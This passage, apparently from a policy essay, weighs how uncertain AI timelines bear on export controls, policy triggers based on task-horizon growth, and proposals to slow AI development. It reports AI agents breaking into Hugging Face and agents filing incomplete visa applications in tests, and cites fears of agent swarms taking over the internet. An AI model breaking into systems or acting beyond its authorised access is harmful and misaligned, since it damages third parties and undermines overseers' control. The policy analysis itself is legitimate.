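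Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replied that conflicting state rules are costly, especially for small companies. That cost exists whichever timeline is right. A strong federal law would reduce it without leaving a gap in regulation, but banning state laws while passing only a weak federal law would be hard to justify to anyone with a short timeline.

### Export controls

Limits on selling advanced chips to China may be good policy if AI arrives early but bad if it arrives late. They leave Chinese developers with less compute at first, but could backfire later by spurring China to build its own chip industry. In his Forethought essay, Ord says the White House considered this danger when it drafted the limits, but was focused on shorter timelines.

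Suppose the controls are worth 10 to the United States if transformative AI arrives before China's chipmakers catch up, and cost it 5 if AI arrives afterwards. They are worth having if the chance *p* of arrival before China catches up satisfies

10 × *p* > 5 × (1 − *p*),

so *p* must be above one third. Kokotajlo gave 28 percent by January 2029 and 63 percent by January 2033. On his forecast the controls fail the test if China catches up in early 2029 and pass it easily if China takes four years longer. Ord's forecast gives only about 10 percent by early 2029 and perhaps 30 percent by 2033, just short of the threshold. So an official needs a forecast for Chinese chips as well as one for AI.

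The 5 for the harm done by the controls is the most doubtful number. China was trying to build a chip industry before the controls and would have continued without them, so they are responsible only for the extra speed. If counting only the extra speed reduces the harm to 2, the threshold falls to one sixth.

Poor enforcement makes the controls worse on any timeline, because China gets chips now and still has a reason to make its own. American policy has wavered. In December 2025 the government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments. On 16 November 2026 the government issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.

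Lau and colleagues report that leaders of both parties in the House of Representatives want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. A ban that expired unless Congress renewed it would better suit the uncertainty about AI timelines, since legislators could check every few years how close China's chipmakers were. But an expiry date can't undo the incentive for China to build its own chip factories, and any it builds because of the controls will still be there after Congress lifts them.

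### Choosing a trigger

A trigger is an observable event, named in advance, that prompts officials to review a decision or start a measure. It lets people who disagree about the date agree on what would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues suggest two:

- AI systems can complete software projects that take several weeks, without help.
- AI systems have substantially automated more than half of AI research.

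Either event, they say, would mean revising the assumptions behind longer timelines.

Both could happen soon. If the task horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, it will reach two weeks of work (80 hours) around the end of 2026. If it doubles every seven months, it will get there in summer 2027. But these dates assume a 50 percent success rate, and the trigger doesn't specify one. Officials who wanted 80 percent would have to wait longer.

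Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26 percent of the company's research, up from under 1 percent six months earlier. If that share kept rising by the same number of points every six months, it would pass one half in early 2027. But leading a task under supervision may not count as substantially automating it, and an outside auditor would have to check the figure before a government could rely on it. Trahan's bill could help with such an audit.

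A trigger also has to come early enough for the measure it starts. If the task horizon doubles every *D* months and a measure takes *L* months to work, the trigger should be

trigger level = danger level ÷ 2^(*L*/*D*).

If officials want a measure in place by the time AI can do month-long tasks (167 hours), they would have to start work on it when AI reaches the task horizon shown in the table.

| Lead time of the measure | Horizon doubles every four months | Horizon doubles every seven months |
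|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 59 hours | 92 hours |
| 1 year | 21 hours | 51 hours |
| 3 years | 20 minutes | about 5 hours |

By METR's central estimates, the best models had passed both figures in the last row by the end of 2025. A government that wants a three-year measure aimed at that level of ability therefore has to begin without waiting for a future score to trigger it. Triggers are more useful for measures that take a few months, such as bringing an already drafted rule into force.

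Past AI milestones rarely changed policy. AI passed professional exams, reached top scores on tests meant to stay hard for years, and gained users very quickly, but Sarma and colleagues observe that no single achievement led to a dramatic change. They explain that people find it hard to choose a meaningful threshold in advance, argue about its importance once AI crosses it, and can't know beforehand what response will be needed. In early 2026 they listed FrontierMath among the tests on which models remained well below experts, and that September Epoch declared the benchmark's hardest tier saturated.

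For these reasons they advise against automatic "trip wires" and would use indicators to structure regular reviews. That is wise for a broad question such as whether to license AI developers, where a misleading score could trigger a rule that does a lot of damage. The advice is less convincing for a small, reversible step. Officials could decide now that a developer must report monthly instead of quarterly if an independent auditor confirms that AI does half of its research. Without such a commitment, a review can easily end in another argument about whether the milestone matters.

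Incidents have had more effect on policy than test scores. In July 2026 many of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Baker Botts reports that pressure from some federal agencies grew after that and similar breaches. Jay Clayton leads the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force, which is considering mandatory incident reports. As an example of why, he cited Anthropic agents that had submitted incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The group's recommendations are due at the start of February 2027. Incidents make good triggers for policy when the early ones are minor, but a government can't rely on them when the first one could be a catastrophe.

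### Proposals to move the date

The measures above take the arrival date as given, but a government that can't act faster might try to delay AI instead. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. Three months later, in September 2026, he called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, hoping to gain an extra year or two.

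Under his plan, independent evaluators would first work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. The leading companies would next coordinate on safety standards and limits, and governments would then cooperate internationally. He isn't asking anyone to stop training models. Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026) quotes his worry that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

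The benefit of delaying AI depends on what other measures are under way. The next table shows the chance that AI arrives before a measure is ready. It uses the first section's invented wide forecast, which has a five-year median, and assumes that a slowdown postpones every possible arrival date by the same amount.

| Lead time of the measure | No slowdown | One-year delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
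| 1 year | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 years | 34% | 24% | 10% |
| 8 years | 62% | 58% | 54% |

Delaying AI by two years helps most with the measure that takes three years to prepare and makes little difference to the one that takes eight. The delay doesn't help if governments haven't started preparing. It also postpones any benefits from the AI, such as new medicines, which is harder to justify if AI was ten years away and most of the preparations would have been ready in time without it.

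Trump rejected the idea the same weekend. He said critics were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins AI wins", so the United States should keep its lead over China. The first objection looks weak after the Hugging Face attack, though that attack was far smaller than the one Amodei fears. The second is more serious. If a rival is six months behind the leading developers and doesn't slow down, a long pause by the leaders postpones transformative AI by only about six months, or somewhat more if the rival was learning from their models. Amodei would probably need China's cooperation to gain a year or two.

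The early signs from China were poor. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect an American monopoly.

Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September 2026. A company can postpone a dangerous product without waiting for its rivals. But it can still use the delayed model internally to build the next one, and the delay doesn't stop competitors from releasing their own models.

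Others doubted the motives behind the appeal. Michael Burry called it self-serving, since a slowdown would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors who were catching up. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, told the two companies they could simply agree not to build superintelligence if their unreleased models were really dangerous. He opposed giving them special regulatory treatment in return.

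Burry's suspicion is reasonable, but slowing down would also hurt the two companies, because both were preparing to sell shares to the public and new capabilities help justify the price. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported Amodei and said that pacing didn't mean stopping. Sacks's suggestion runs into the problem of rivals again, because an agreement between the two companies wouldn't bind anyone else.

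Governments can support Amodei's first step without deciding whether to slow AI down. Evaluators inside a company don't delay anything by themselves, but they could tell officials when an unreleased model has passed a trigger. Their reports would be useful whether AI arrives in 2027 or 2040, provided the company can't remove the most informative evidence before officials see it.
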